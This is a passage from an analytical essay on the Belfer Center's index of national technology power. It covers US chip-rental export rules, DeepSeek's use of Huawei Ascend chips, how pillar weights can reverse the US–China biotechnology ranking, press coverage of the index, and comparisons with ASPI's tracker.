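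In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules for data centres outside the United States. Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy leading Nvidia chips had still been able to rent time on them abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Lawmakers are also examining whether officials mishandled a Singapore investigation into chip diversion that involves Nvidia.

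Limits on renting give Chinese developers another reason to use Huawei's chips. Rosenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China had no viable alternative to Nvidia's chips and software or TSMC's manufacturing, but that is no longer true for running models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek serves substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950.

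DeepSeek published figures for two hours of this service. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, partly because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input. Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second, much faster than anyone reads. The figures don't include how many chips or users the service has.

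The number of chips is still the main constraint. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs, although they expect it to depend mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, but that figure doesn't reliably show how many chips Chinese fabs can make, because Huawei obtained chips from TSMC.

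If Huawei sells more chips, China's share of the design market will rise, and so will its design score. China already has the full score for fabrication because it has the most capacity, so more advanced fabs can't raise that score.

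## How the ranking was used in debates on technological competition

Rosenbach and colleagues were the first to use the index in a policy argument. Their report advises the US and European governments, and the scores support some of this advice much better than the rest. The press mostly covered the report's finding that China could overtake the United States soonest in biotechnology, rather than its advice.

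### The authors' recommendations

The report's most general recommendation is for the United States to work more closely with its allies, above all Europe, Japan and South Korea. The scores partly support this. They show that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are strong in chip fabrication, where the United States lags. The published ratios also imply that the combined American and European total is about twice China's.

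However, adding up the allies' totals assumes that they would act together, which no pillar measures. Rosenbach and colleagues note that leading Japanese and South Korean chip companies depend heavily on the Chinese market. That gives both countries a reason to be cautious about joining American measures against China.

The report also criticizes cuts to academic research funding and urges Washington to end its clashes with universities and reverse "volatile actions on trade". The scores mostly describe 2023, so they can't show the effects of these 2025 policies. Rosenbach and colleagues argue that American strength comes largely from money and skilled people, so losing either would weaken the country. That is plausible, but these two pillars explain only part of the American lead, because China leads on human capital in AI and biotechnology and on economic resources in semiconductors.

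A third proposal is an American "tech fund" to help makers of chipmaking tools find customers outside China and to share the initial risk. The idea comes from a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article by Christopher Thomas and Sarah Kreps, who argued for American investment in innovation abroad. The index measures each country's share of the equipment market but not where toolmakers sell their machines, so the case for the fund depends on company accounts such as those of Applied Materials. The same endnote cites an argument for stricter controls on equipment, which would further reduce toolmakers' sales in China.

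For Europe, the report recommends market integration, joint public funding, a central route for approving biotechnologies and possibly a shared "AI Moonshot Fund". The Europe entry can't be used to estimate what these measures would add, because it already treats the seven countries as one.

Rosenbach and colleagues' advice that Europe create a more favourable regulatory environment for AI conflicts with the index's scoring. The Regulatory pillar for AI counts laws passed, so a country gains points by legislating, whether its laws help developers or restrict them.

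### How close China is in biotechnology

Rosenbach and colleagues find that the United States is slightly ahead of China in biotechnology. The table lists the nine pillars and, where the report indicates it, which country is stronger in each.

| Pillar | Weight | What the index counts | Stronger country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | 25% | Employees of top companies, and research papers | China |
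| Pharmaceutical Production | 20% | Patents for biological materials, biotechnology and drugs | China |
| Genetic Engineering | 15% | Research papers, and notable milestones | United States |
| Vaccine Research | 15% | Research papers, and COVID-19 vaccines developed or in trials | United States |
| Economic Resources | 10% | Public and private funding | Not stated |
| Agricultural Technology | 5% | Genetically modified crops approved or developed | United States |
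| Security | 5% | Ability to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats | United States |
| Global Player | 2.5% | Membership of international bodies, and treaty violations | Not stated |
| Regulatory | 2.5% | How far the rules permit gene editing | Not stated |

The two pillars China leads carry 45% of the weight, and the four the United States leads carry 40%. Since the United States still has the higher total, it must lead its pillars by larger margins or gain points on the remaining three.

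The Pharmaceutical Production pillar is misleadingly named, because it counts patents rather than medicines. A company that doubled its output of antibiotics would not raise its country's score. Rosenbach and colleagues nevertheless describe China as dominant in production and attribute this to public investment and state-backed manufacturing, neither of which the pillar measures.

The law firm Steptoe cites the index in an analysis of biotechnology, which also mentions a May 2024 survey in which 79% of American biotechnology firms had dealings with Chinese contract manufacturers. The survey shows how much American companies rely on Chinese plants, but it has no effect on the index's score.

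The forecast that China could soon take the lead also depends on how fast the gap is closing, not just how narrow it is. The index can't show this because it is the first edition and there are no earlier scores to compare. Rosenbach and colleagues write that China is "steadily closing the gap" in several sectors, but they have to rely on other sources for that trend.

### What changing the weights can do

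According to endnote 45 of the report, small changes to the pillar weights can put China ahead of the United States in biotechnology. The note is attached to a sentence about the four most heavily weighted pillars. The executive summary presents the biotechnology finding without this caveat.

A hypothetical example shows how a small change in weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose the United States leads China by 2 points in the sector. On the scale from 0 to 1, it is 0.4 ahead on Vaccine Research and 0.2 behind on Human Capital. Each percentage point of weight moved from vaccines to human capital then reduces the American lead by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 points. Moving four percentage points, so that human capital counts for 29% and vaccines for 11%, would put China ahead by 0.4 points.

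The report does not show that 25% is a better weight for human capital than 29%. The scores are therefore better evidence that the two countries are roughly level than that the United States leads.

The overall ranking is much less sensitive to the weights of the five sectors. The American lead in the composite score is a weighted average of the American leads in the sectors:

overall lead = sum of (sector weight × American lead in that sector)

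The United States leads China in every sector of the index, so no choice of sector weights can put China first. Even if biotechnology counted for 100% of the score, the United States would still lead by a small margin.

This guarantee no longer holds if the pillar weights also change. A dashboard user could put China ahead in biotechnology and then raise that sector's weight, but the sector would need nearly all the weight for China to rank first overall. If the overall American lead is about 20 points and the biotechnology gap is close to zero, the American lead in the other four sectors averages about 25 points. If China led biotechnology by one point, the sector would need more than 96% of the weight.

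Changes in semiconductors matter more. Swapping the weights of chip design and fabrication would close perhaps half of the overall gap between the United States and China, or slightly more, so China would still need other changes in its favour to come first. New data could help China, but could also help the United States, for example if the index counted leading AI researchers instead of papers. The United States is therefore fairly secure in first place overall, but not in biotechnology.

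### How the press used the results

CNBC reported on the index the day the Belfer Center released it, and NBC DFW, a Texas television station, also carried the story. The story opened with the biotechnology finding and quoted the sentence about a narrow gap that could "quickly shift the global balance of power". Steptoe repeated the finding. Neither CNBC nor Steptoe mentioned that small changes in the weights reverse the order.

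CNBC and Steptoe both used the index alongside other evidence. Cynthia Tong, one of the report's authors, told CNBC that China has more flexible regulation and can bring products out faster. She may be right, but the index's Regulatory pillar covers rules on gene editing, not how long drug approvals take. Steptoe warned that China might use its position in biotechnology supply chains as leverage, as it had done with rare earths, and that new protectionist policies could hurt American companies. These are arguments about dependence, which the biotechnology score doesn't measure.

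Fair Observer's *Geopolitics by Design* (2025) credits the index with showing that companies treat chips, data and DNA as strategic assets. The index does not measure how companies regard their assets, so this is the commentator's interpretation.

In India, exam-preparation sites used the index mainly to compare their country with others. StudyIQ took India's position as a sign that the country lags behind powers such as the United States and China. GS Times noted that India scored below France but above Russia, Canada and Australia. Such comparisons are unreliable because India has about 15 points, and a few points from the smaller pillars could change its rank. The Belfer Center makes a similar comparison in its report on France, describing the country's 9th place as in line with its 7th place in GDP. The two ranks are bound to be somewhat similar because the index counts most resources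 in absolute amounts.

### Little evidence of use in government

There is little evidence that the index has affected policy. Web searches turn up no congressional hearing or government report that cites it, although such citations can be hard to find. The Belfer Center lists the index first under "Our Impact in 2025" in its annual report but doesn't name a law, hearing or decision in which the index played a part.

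Rosenbach told CNBC that he expected more American pressure on China and thought cooperation on biotechnology and AI especially unlikely. For the second view, he cited a report by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology rather than his own index. The commission, a bipartisan body set up by Congress, would be an obvious user of the index, but its report came out in April 2025, two months before the index appeared. The report recommended that the US government spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years.

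In December, NSCEB's staff returned to the subject in *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), which argues that the United States is losing its lead even faster than the commission had thought. This closely fits the index's finding, but the paper's references don't include the index, and the agreement is no sign that one influenced the other.

### Drug trials, licences and sales

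The NSCEB paper uses different evidence from the index. China listed more than 7,100 clinical trials in a World Health Organization registry in 2024, against about 6,000 for the United States. The paper attributes this to reforms that began in 2015. Since 2018, for instance, companies in China have been able to start a trial if the regulator does not object within a fixed period, whereas approval could previously take more than a year.

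Chinese companies also license more of their drugs abroad. Their share of licensing deals with at least $50 million paid upfront rose from 5% in 2022 to 42% in the first quarter of 2025. A single quarter can be unusual, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The deals are good evidence that Chinese companies invent valuable drugs. But a licence gives the buyer the right to develop or sell the drug, so the deals also show that these companies often rely on foreign partners to bring their drugs to market.

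Some figures became less accurate as they circulated. Steptoe reports that American firms signed licensing deals worth $18.3 billion with Chinese companies in a single month. NSCEB gives the same sum for the first half of 2025, which would make the monthly average about $3 billion.

Measured by sales, the countries' positions look very different. *China’s Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands US Response*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, puts China's share of the global biotechnology market in 2024 at 4.8%, compared with 35% for the United States and 31% for Europe. But the paper also reports that Chinese companies ran nearly a third of the world's trials of the most innovative drugs in 2025, up from 5% a decade earlier.

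These figures are compatible because trials come years before sales. China's share of the market may rise if enough of the new drugs succeed, though many drugs fail in trials. The index counts neither drug sales nor trials, apart from those of COVID-19 vaccines, so it leaves out the strongest evidence of both China's rise and America's remaining lead. The figures on trials and licences are better evidence than the index's score that China is catching up, because they cover several years.

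### A tracker that puts China far ahead

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) Critical Technology Tracker seems to contradict the index. According to the University of Utah's *Global tech landscape shifts in ASPI's 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), China leads in 66 of the tracker's 74 technologies and the United States in eight. In the index, the United States leads in all five sectors.

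The Belfer index and ASPI's tracker measure different things. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), a Strategist article on ASPI's own website, explains that the tracker measures research performance, not a country's overall strength. The tracker counts only the most-cited 10% of papers. A country can publish many such papers on chip design, for example, without having companies that sell advanced chips.

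The index uses ASPI's data too, but combines them with other figures. Research papers count toward one pillar each in AI, semiconductors and space, and three each in biotechnology and quantum technology. Together these pillars are worth 27.5 of the composite score's 100 points, but most of them also include other measures, such as patents or employees. If every measure within a pillar counts equally, papers account for about 16.5 points, and the rest come from measures such as money, market shares and satellites.

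China can therefore lead in most fields of research and still come second in the index. The tracker's total of 66 also counts a narrow lead the same as a wide one, while the index gives more points for a wider lead.

A government deciding where to fund research would learn more from the tracker, while one deciding on export controls would learn more from the index's figures on chips. Highly cited papers may be an early sign of future capability, particularly in young fields such as quantum technology. They show less about who can make advanced chips today, because that also requires factories, machines and experience.

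Charles Wessner, co-author of a study of American chipmaking for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, took a position between these two rankings. He told a U.S. House hearing in April 2026 that China had matched or surpassed the United States in several emerging and foundational technologies. The index's more detailed results are compatible with his claim, since they put China ahead in quantum sensing and communication.

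### Invention and adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding raises a more basic objection to rankings of this kind. He argues that a country gains most from a new technology by spreading it through its economy, so the country that invents it may not benefit most. Rosenbach and colleagues quote him in an endnote as writing that differences in long-term growth among leading countries are "shaped more by imitation than innovation".

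If Ding is right, the index measures the wrong stage of the process, because it counts AI models and papers but not how many hospitals, factories or offices use AI. Two countries with equal scores could gain very different amounts from the technology, and a country with few inventions of its own could do well by adopting foreign ones. Including adoption might help either the United States or China, and the index does not show which.

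The report contains an example of the problem, though at an earlier stage than the one Ding describes. Japan's private funding for biotechnology is nearly three times Britain's and about double Germany's, but Rosenbach and colleagues find that Japan doesn't have a proportional lead in vaccines, drugs or genetic engineering. They blame regulatory delays, cautious investors and weak links between research and industry. This funding still adds to Japan's score, even where it produces few results.

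Ding's argument is less convincing for some kinds of power. The United States could restrict China's access to advanced chips because American and allied companies design the chips and make the tools needed to produce them. Widespread use of chips would not have given it that ability. Invention and production matter most when one country wants to deny a technology to another, while adoption matters more for long-term growth. The index defines power broadly enough to include both, but its pillars cover the ability to deny technology much better than the capacity for long-term growth.
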